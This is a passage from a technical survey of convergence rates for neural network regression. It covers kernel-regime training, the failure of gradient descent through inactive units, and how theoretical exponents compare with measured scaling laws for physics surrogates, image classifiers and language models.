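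This does not fully explain double descent. The peak in the table is at 5 units, or about 40 parameters, whereas in linear regression it occurs where the number of parameters equals the number of observations. The networks are also penalized, so they do not fit the noise exactly. The peak may also be only an artifact of the proof. For essentially the same targets, with bounded Y, Yang and Zhou's bound matches the rate of Wang and Lin's best narrow network, up to logarithmic factors, at that network's width and every larger width. So with a suitable budget, the risk bound falls as width increases and then stays low.

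### Fitting the noise exactly

Without a penalty, a large enough network can reduce the training loss to zero. Whether it then predicts well depends on the distribution of the inputs. *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD* (Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, 2021) and *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (Drews and Kohler, 2024) both cite a result by Kohler and Krzyżak that such networks fail for some distributions. For example, suppose the inputs take only n different values, all equally likely. About 37% of these values occur exactly once in a sample of n. At each of them, a network that fits the data as closely as possible predicts the one observed Y, noise included, so the network's excess risk is at least about 0.37γ² however large n is.

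If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a network can instead fit the noisy points exactly with spikes so narrow that new inputs almost never land on them. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári consider it unclear whether gradient descent finds such networks. Yang and Zhou leave open whether the exact fit with the smallest path norm converges to the target.

### Wide networks as kernel regression

The positive results so far assume that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Many of the known rates for gradient descent itself apply to networks so wide that their weights hardly move during training.

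When thousands of weights change together, each has to change only slightly to alter the output. A first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights is then accurate, and in this expansion the network is a linear function of its weights. Gradient descent on such a model is a form of kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from the similarity K(x, Xᵢ) between a new input and each training input. The similarity function that arises here is the neural tangent kernel. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed random output weights of equal size, it is

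K(u, v) = u·v · (π − θ)/(2π),

where u and v are the two inputs with a 1 appended and θ is the angle between them. The second factor is the probability that a randomly chosen hidden unit is active for both inputs.

In kernel regression the number of training steps plays the part of the network size. We can split the target into components, the eigenfunctions of the kernel, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … . After t steps of constant size, gradient descent has learned most of the components whose λⱼ is above about 1/t and hardly any of the others. Each learned component adds noise of about γ²/n. If the target has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, the unlearned components contribute at most about 1/t. For inputs with a bounded density, λⱼ is of order j^(−(d+1)/d), so about t^(d/(d+1)) components are learned and the risk is of order

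1/t + t^(d/(d+1))/n.

The two terms are equal at t = n^((d+1)/(2d+1)), and the risk is then of order n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)). Ignoring constants, for d = 4 and a million observations, we should stop after about 2,200 steps, and the risk is about 0.0005. If we continue, the network fits more of the noise.

Yang and Li (2024) proved in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* that a finite ReLU network trained in this way has the same rate as kernel regression. Only the hidden layer is trained. The inputs may have any density on a bounded region, although the exponent of the rate depends on the eigenvalues and hence on that density. The theorem requires a width of at least order d^(5/2) / risk^12.5, which is about 10^43 hidden units in the example. Earlier theorems required about n^24 units, or 10^144.

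The exponent (d+1)/(2d+1) is above 1/2 in every dimension, but the targets have to be very smooth when d is large. Stone's formula gives this exponent for smoothness β = (d+1)/2, which is 50.5 at d = 100.

For targets that are only Lipschitz, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári obtained the rate n^(−2/(2+d)) with a smooth activation and inputs on a sphere, provided that the data contain no noise. Their proof uses the fact that the trained network is smooth, so its prediction at a new input is close to its prediction at the nearest training input. Noise-free data would allow a faster rate, since copying the response of the nearest training input already gives order n^(−2/d) for d ≥ 3. With noise, they stop training after at most about n^(1/3) steps. They also have to assume that the target lies in the kernel's function space, and their bound has a second term that shrinks only if the target is smoother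 than a general member of that space. (Yang and Li list the noisy result as suboptimal partly because the noise variance appears in the bound. But Kuzborskij and Szepesvári bound the total risk, which includes that variance, and not the excess risk.)

Networks that behave no differently from kernel regression also share its limits. If the stopping time does not depend on the responses, the method is linear, so the n^(−1/2) limit for functions with jumps applies. Wang and Lin proved that random-feature models, in which the hidden units are set at random and only the output weights are trained, suffer from the curse of dimensionality on the path-norm class, much as Barron found for basis functions fixed in advance.

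*Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (Yang and Li, March 2026) goes beyond plain kernel regression for polynomials of fixed degree k on the unit sphere. Yang and Li add features to a wide ReLU network and, during training, project it onto the part of the kernel's function space that contains low-degree polynomials. For evenly spread inputs and n at least of order d^(2k), the risk is of order d^k/n. With d = 10, k = 2 and a million observations, d^k/n is about 0.0001. A polynomial of degree k has about d^k coefficients, so ordinary least squares on those coefficients would have the same rate if we knew the degree. When the degree is unknown, a second procedure finds it. The theorem depends on the projection and does not cover ordinary gradient descent.

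### Guessing the hidden units

Michael Kohler and coauthors take a different approach, which covers ordinary Hölder smoothness. Their estimator is a weighted sum of K small deep networks computed in parallel. The activation is the logistic function, the inner weights start at random values, and the output weights start at zero. Gradient descent takes such small steps that the inner weights stay near their starting values, while the output weights adapt to the data. If K is large enough, some of the small networks will by chance start close to those a good approximation needs. Drews and Kohler call this representation guessing, as opposed to representation learning. They proved that the excess risk of such an estimator goes to zero for every distribution in which Y has a finite variance, but did not establish how fast.

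Kohler then proved the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε) for every β and every ε > 0. The size of the network is a power of n, but the exponent is enormous. The conditions that Kohler and Krzyżak (2025) list for this theorem in *Statistically guided deep learning* imply that K must exceed n^200,966 when β = 2 and d = 4. They acknowledge that nobody could compute this estimator in practice and propose an algorithm that chooses the step size and the number of steps from the data.

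For the new algorithm they bound the risk by a constant times the approximation error near the starting weights plus

A^d/n^(1−ε),

where the weights of the input layer start between −A and A and the range of the other inner weights is fixed. So A^d takes the place of the capacity V, and 1/A that of the cell width h in a regressogram. The best A is again about n^(1/(2β+d)), or 5.6 for β = 2, d = 4 and a million observations.

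The range of the starting weights also affected the fit in a small simulation with one input and 100 observations. A network with a standard initialization fitted a nearly constant function and had a squared error of 0.013. Three networks with a very wide range for the input weights followed the curve, with errors between 0.007 and 0.011.

Kohler and Krzyżak (2024), in *Rate of convergence of over-parametrized deep neural network regression estimates*, extended the theory to stochastic gradient descent, which uses one observation per step. They also showed that this method can avoid the curse of dimensionality for some structured targets, though with only half the optimal exponent. For sums of functions that each depend on one weighted sum of the inputs, the exponent is β/(2β+1), which at β = 2 is 0.4 instead of the optimal 0.8. For general compositions, the network's size has to grow exponentially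 with n.

The results for gradient-based training cover the following cases, ignoring logarithms and arbitrarily small losses in the exponent:

| Result | Targets | Networks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, no noise | Lipschitz | one hidden layer, smooth activation | n^(−2/(2+d)) |
| Yang and Li, 2024 | kernel's function space | one hidden layer, ReLU | n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)) for a bounded input density |
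| Yang and Li, 2026 | polynomials of degree k on a sphere | one hidden layer, ReLU with extra features and projection | d^k/n |
| Kohler and Krzyżak, 2024 | Hölder, all β | small deep logistic networks in parallel | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) |
| Kohler and Krzyżak, 2024 | compositions of β-smooth functions of t variables, β ≥ 1 | the same, exponentially many | n^(−β/(2β+t)) for the slowest component |

### When training misses the optimum

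Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) proved in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* that training can also fail. They consider a fully connected network of any fixed size, with random starting weights and an activation that is constant on some interval, such as the ReLU. If the target is not constant, with positive probability the risk never approaches the lowest risk possible for that architecture. This holds for stochastic gradient descent, its variant Adam, and many other methods.

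The failure comes from inactive units. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent never updates them. If this happens to a whole layer, the network remains a constant function for the rest of training.

In a network with one hidden layer, a single input in [0,1] and standard normal starting weights, each unit is inactive from the start with probability 3/8. The probability that all units are inactive is 0.7% in a network with five units and about 10^(−21) in one with 50.

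Depth makes total failure more likely. A later layer receives only non-negative inputs, so it is inactive if all its incoming weights and biases are negative. A layer of width 2 has six weights and biases, which are all negative with probability 1/64. A network of width 2 with 300 layers therefore has about a 99% chance of containing an inactive layer. Do and colleagues proved that the probability of failure approaches 1 if the depth grows fast enough relative to the width. But this calculation requires extreme depth for any normal width, because the probability per layer is only 2^(−110) even at width 10.

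These results do not contradict the rates for gradient descent. Do and colleagues ask whether the risk converges to the exact optimum for a fixed architecture, while a good rate requires only that the optimization gap be small compared with the other errors. In the example with one input, a network of 100 units starts with about 37 inactive units and may never match the best network of that size. But it can do as well as a network of about 63 units, which changes the approximation error only by a constant factor. The theorem does not apply to Kohler's networks, because their activation, the logistic function, is not constant on any interval.

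## Predicted rates against measured learning curves

If a network's excess risk falls as a power of the sample size, its learning curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the steepness of the line is the exponent. To compare measured curves with the theory, we have to separate approximation error from estimation error. We can measure how approximation error depends on network size by training networks of different sizes on enough data to make estimation error negligible. To measure how fast estimation error falls with more data, we vary the sample size and use a network large enough that approximation error is negligible.

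Real inputs rarely fill the whole cube, so we replace d with their intrinsic dimension t, as theorems such as those in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) allow. For networks of fixed depth, the capacity V is the number of parameters W apart from logarithms. The theory then gives these exponents:

| What varies | Conditions | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
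| Network size W | ample data | 2β/t |
| Sample size n | noisy data, best network size | 2β/(2β+t) |
| Sample size n | no noise, large network | 2β/t |
| Sample size n | small network of fixed size | 1, for the loss above its limit |

The exponent is larger without noise because a polynomial through the nearest few data points, which are about n^(−1/t) away, is already accurate to order n^(−β/t). The last row of the table shows the term V/n with V held fixed.

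### Regression with a known dimension

Particle physics provides an unusually clean test because the training data contain almost no noise and the intrinsic dimension is known to be 3k − 4, where k is the number of particles leaving the collision. The likelihood of a collision's outcome depends on its squared amplitude, which physicists can calculate almost exactly but often slowly, so they train networks to predict it from the particles' momenta. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) did this for eleven processes with up to a million training points.

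They compared the measured exponents with 4/t, which is 2β/t for β = 2. The table below gives their fitted exponents for networks with a million parameters. The last column shows the smoothness β at which 2β/t equals the measured exponent.

| Outgoing particles | Dimension t | 4/t | Measured data exponent | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 and 2.2 | 1.7 and 2.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 3.1 to 4.8 |
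| 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 1.0 | 3.7 to 4.0 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 4.2 |

The exponent falls as the dimension rises, as predicted, but with three or more outgoing particles it is well above 4/t. This is unsurprising, because amplitudes are very smooth away from their singularities and 4/t assumes only two derivatives. With two outgoing particles, more of the data lie close to singularities, where the amplitude changes sharply. The process with the stronger singularities has the lower exponent, 1.7, the only one in the table below 4/t.

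Planning with an exponent of 4/t overestimates the data needed. For one process with t = 8, Bahl and colleagues trained two small networks, one on 100 points and the other on 320, in under four minutes altogether. The two losses gave an exponent of 0.94 and a correct forecast that 17,000 points would reduce the loss to 0.001. An exponent of 4/t = 0.5 would have given a forecast of 560,000 points.

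Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, also found large exponents. They trained networks to recover three physical parameters from simulated images of a magnetic material, using between 224 and 114,688 images. The data exponents for squared error were roughly 1 to 2, depending on the parameter and the network. If the images varied only with the three parameters, t would be 3 and 4/t would be 1.3, which is within the measured range. With noisy labels, the minimax exponent cannot exceed 1.

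### Why the pixel count gives the wrong answer

An image in the CIFAR-10 data set has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. For β = 2, the plain Hölder rate has a size exponent of 4/3,072 = 0.0013, and halving the error would take 2^768, or about 10^231, times as many parameters. Measured exponents for the error rate on CIFAR-10 are about 0.5, so in practice halving the error takes about four times as many parameters. For the formula to give an exponent of 0.5, the target would need 768 derivatives.

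More data would help just as little, because with an exponent of 4/3,076, ten times as many images would reduce the risk by 0.3%. The plain rate is a guarantee for the worst target, so faster learning does not contradict it, but the rate cannot explain gains as large as those people observe.

An intrinsic dimension can. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, mention an independent estimate of about 8 for CIFAR-10, and 4/8 is exactly 0.5. (They warn that the comparison is not clean, partly because the exponent is for the error rate and not the loss.)

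### Synthetic tasks and image classifiers

Sharma and Kaplan proposed that loss falls with network size W with exponent 4/t. They treat a ReLU network as a function made of about W linear pieces, each covering a region of width W^(−1/t). On a smooth target, each piece's error scales as the square of that width, so the squared-error loss scales as W^(−4/t).

To test this, they generated targets with randomly initialized "teacher" networks that depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained smaller "student" networks to imitate them. New training inputs were always available, so only the approximation error mattered. They also measured the dimension t separately from the values in the students' last hidden layer, using the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In t dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−t) of the points, which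 is a quarter for t = 2 and about one in a thousand for t = 10.

The measured dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent, for both squared error and cross-entropy. The actual number of inputs fit this relation less well, with a straight-line slope of 5.5 instead of 4. Selecting the most nonlinear teachers lowered the slope to 4.6, so part of the discrepancy arose because random teachers tend to be simpler than general functions of their inputs.

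A small image classifier on CIFAR-10 also fitted the formula well, but power laws on three other image sets were less clear. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) reports similarly mixed results from varying the amount of data. The exponent was close to 4/t for synthetic teachers, but its relation to the measured dimension was unclear on standard image sets.

They distinguish this "resolution-limited" regime, in which either the data or the network limits how finely the model can divide up the inputs, from a "variance-limited" one. To test the variance-limited regime, they trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on much larger data sets. The gap between the loss and its limit shrank as 1/n across data sets, architectures and loss functions, as the term V/n implies for fixed V. This is probably the best confirmation of how the estimation term depends on n,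 but it applies only when there are far more data points than parameters.

Two of their other experiments suggest that the data exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories left it unchanged, whereas adding noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it a great deal.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding ones. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next.

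For GPT-type models, Sharma and Kaplan took a published model-size exponent of 0.076, which equals 4/t when the dimension t is about 53. They measured a dimension of at least 90. This is consistent with their theory, which requires only that the exponent be at least 4/t, but they had hoped for equality. Tokens from a single passage gave a dimension of about 7, so one dimension may not describe text well.

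In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) proved the rate n^(−2β/(2β+t)) for transformers with β ≤ 1 and noise-free data on a manifold. They then trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple children's stories. The measured data exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the 2/(2+t) predicted for β = 1.

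That is less impressive than it sounds, because any t between about 11 and 18 gives an exponent in the observed range. Havrilla and Liao's estimates of t were often around 15, but using a larger model raised the estimate for one data set from 15.6 to 20.0, which lowers the predicted exponent from 0.11 to 0.09. They also assumed β = 1. With β = 2 and t = 15.6, the predicted exponent would be 0.20.

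Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent without using smoothness or dimension. They measure two properties of a text. The correlation between tokens k places apart falls like k^(−c), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous k, approaches its limit like k^(−g). With n training tokens, sampling noise hides correlations smaller than about n^(−1/2), so the model can use only the last n^(1/(2c)) tokens. If it learns to use those quickly, its loss above the limit is of order

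n^(−g/(2c)).

For the children's stories, g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives a predicted rate of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted rate is 0.141. Both agree, within the uncertainties, with the learning curves of models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained from scratch, although the test reached only a few tens of tokens of usable context.

Havrilla and Liao used the same collection of stories, found an exponent of at most 0.15, and also reported close agreement with their theory. The two groups trained different models over different ranges and fitted the curves differently. Since a measured exponent depends this much on the procedure, we cannot use agreement to within 0.02 to decide which theory is right.

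### The fitted law for language models

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and coauthors fitted one formula to the losses of many language models, in a study known by the name of its main model, Chinchilla. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives their constants as

loss = 1.69 + 406/W^0.339 + 411/n^0.285,

where n is the number of training tokens. The floor of 1.69 is the unpredictability of text and plays the part of the noise variance γ². The other two terms resemble the approximation and estimation terms.

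The floor has a large effect on measured exponents. According to this formula, a very large model's loss falls from 2.81 at a billion tokens to 2.00 at 100 billion. A straight line through these two points on a log-log plot gives an exponent of 0.075, even though the loss above the floor falls with exponent 0.285. The theory concerns excess risk, so we should subtract the floor before fitting an exponent. Havrilla and Liao fitted straight lines to the loss itself, as did the study behind the exponent of 0.076. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) divides 2 by published exponents to get dimensions, which gives 26 for an exponent of 0.076 and 6 for 0.339. It sensibly treats these dimensions as order-of-magnitude estimates.

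The constants are also uncertain. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which runs an optimizer from 4,500 starting points to fit all five constants at once. When *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the law to 240 of the original data points, the floor rose to 1.82, the size exponent to 0.348 and the data exponent to 0.366. The numerator of the term in n rose from 411 to 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that fitted constants nearly always depend on which range of the data the fit includes.

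### The missing growth term

At a fixed sample size, the bound V^(−2β/t) + V/n eventually rises as the network grows. The fitted law has no term that rises with model size, so it predicts that a larger model is better however little data we have. There is a best size only if we limit the computing budget, which is about 6Wn operations. As *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) explains, the best W then grows as the budget to the power b/(a+b), where a and b are the size and data exponents. This power is 0.46 with the original constants and 0.51 with the refitted ones.

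One reason is that V/n charges a network for every function it could compute, while training may reach only some of them. Suppose that early stopping or a penalty on the weights limits the network to an effective capacity U, which can be anything up to V. Write a = 2β/t. With the best choice of U, the bound becomes

min over U ≤ V of (U^(−a) + U/n).

If V is below n^(1/(1+a)), the best choice is about V itself, and the bound is of order V^(−a). If V is larger, the extra capacity goes unused and the bound is of order n^(−a/(1+a)). Up to a constant factor, both cases together give

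V^(−a) + n^(−a/(1+a)),

which has the same form as the fitted law. Yang and Zhou's theorem for penalized networks with one hidden layer is a rigorous result of this kind.

We can check this version's prediction without knowing β or t, because both exponents depend only on a. Havrilla and Liao did this for two sets of published exponents. The last row adds the refit.

| Fit | Size exponent a | Predicted data exponent a/(1+a) | Measured data exponent |
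|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no floor | 0.076 | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and coauthors | 0.339 | 0.25 | 0.285 |
| Refit of the same data | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

Under the classical trade-off, the data exponent should be smaller than the size exponent, but it is larger in two of the three fits. Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that data exponents are usually slightly larger and that this conflicts with the trade-off. The refitted exponents are nearly equal, as the theory predicts for noise-free data, but this may be a coincidence because text is far from noise-free.

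The way people train language models also hides any growth term. *DIVER-1* (2025), a study of brain recordings, points out that the Chinchilla law assumes plentiful data and a single pass over them. The model then trains on each example only once and has little opportunity to fit its noise. In a variant of the law that covers repeated passes, repeated data are almost as useful as new data for up to about four passes, after which the benefit drops sharply.

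Experiments at a fixed sample size also show little growth in error as networks get larger. Bahri and colleagues trained networks on about 100 examples, with widths much larger than that number. As width increased, the loss approached a limit, and its distance from that limit was proportional to one over the width. In the magnetic images, the error generally fell as networks grew from 80,000 to 10 million parameters. With the smaller data sets, it tended to level off for the largest networks, and it rose slightly in some cases with 224 or 448 images. For the particle process with five outgoing particles, the fitted curves give an error of 0.28 for 10,000 parameters and 0.17 for a million, both with 100 training points.

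The magnetic and particle data contain almost no noise to fit, so they are a weak test of the growth term. Sharma and Kaplan did see overfitting on CIFAR-10, and recorded each network's loss at the point in training where the test loss was lowest. This early stopping limits the effective capacity, so the resulting curve cannot show how much a fully trained network would have overfitted.

### Explaining the mismatches

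Real targets may be easier to learn than the worst one in the Hölder ball. Sharma and Kaplan tested this with the sum of two teacher networks that had three inputs each. The measured dimension was about 6, but the exponent was close to 4/3, as for a single three-input teacher. When one teacher had three inputs and the other had six, the exponent was roughly that of the six-input teacher. This agrees with the theory of composed functions, in which the slowest component sets the rate. We do not know whether language or photographs have this kind of structure.

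In kernel regression, *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) confirmed on synthetic data that the exponent depends on the target's smoothness as well as on the inputs. For language models, the smoothness β has to be guessed. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) tried a range of values and found predictions of "comparable magnitude" to the measured exponents, but not close agreement. The formula predicts little if we can choose β after seeing the data.

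Errors in the measured dimension are large for text. For GPT models of about the same size, Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90, while Havrilla and Liao measured about 16. The two groups sampled tokens differently and used different estimators. Sharma and Kaplan's formula gives a size exponent of at most 0.044 for their dimension, and Havrilla and Liao's gives about 0.13 for theirs. The measured exponent is 0.076.

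On synthetic data, Sharma and Kaplan found the two-neighbour method reliable only up to about 20 dimensions. In the particle experiments, where the true dimension is at most 11, well-trained networks recovered it with small errors. But an estimator can also return a plausible number when no such dimension exists. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) shows this for addition modulo a whole number, a task whose inputs do not form a smooth surface. The fitted exponent there also changed by half between problem sizes, although the theory did not predict this change.

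Insufficient training can flatten a learning curve. An earlier study of the particle data found that networks stopped improving beyond about 10,000 points. Bahl and colleagues traced this to that study's limit of 100 passes over the data, and the error kept falling when they trained for longer. Čadež and Kim obtained clean power laws for large networks only when they gradually reduced the step size. Even with good training, the slope may not have settled. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) cites evidence from a solvable model that the local exponent keeps changing well beyond practical computing budgets.

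Cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to many categories, so it too behaves like squared error near the true probabilities. The teacher experiments confirmed that the two losses have the same exponent. But the targets in those experiments were smooth probabilities, whereas the next token in a text is often almost certain, which makes the resemblance to squared error much weaker. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that in such cases the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, produces an exponent of 1/3 during training, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients.

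This is still a hypothesis. Bahri and colleagues' results with noisy images are evidence against it as a general rule, because the noise changed a classifier's exponent. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predict for stories and Wikipedia also differ, but only by about one and a half standard errors.

The experiments compare exponents, which set the slopes of learning curves on log-log axes. A constant factor moves a curve up or down without changing its slope, so the experiments do not test whether factors such as Ou and Bölcskei's 3,600 are realistic. Large constants could still distort a measured exponent if they delay the point at which the final rate sets in. Checking this would require a target of known smoothness and dimension and a range of sample sizes wide enough to show the slope changing.
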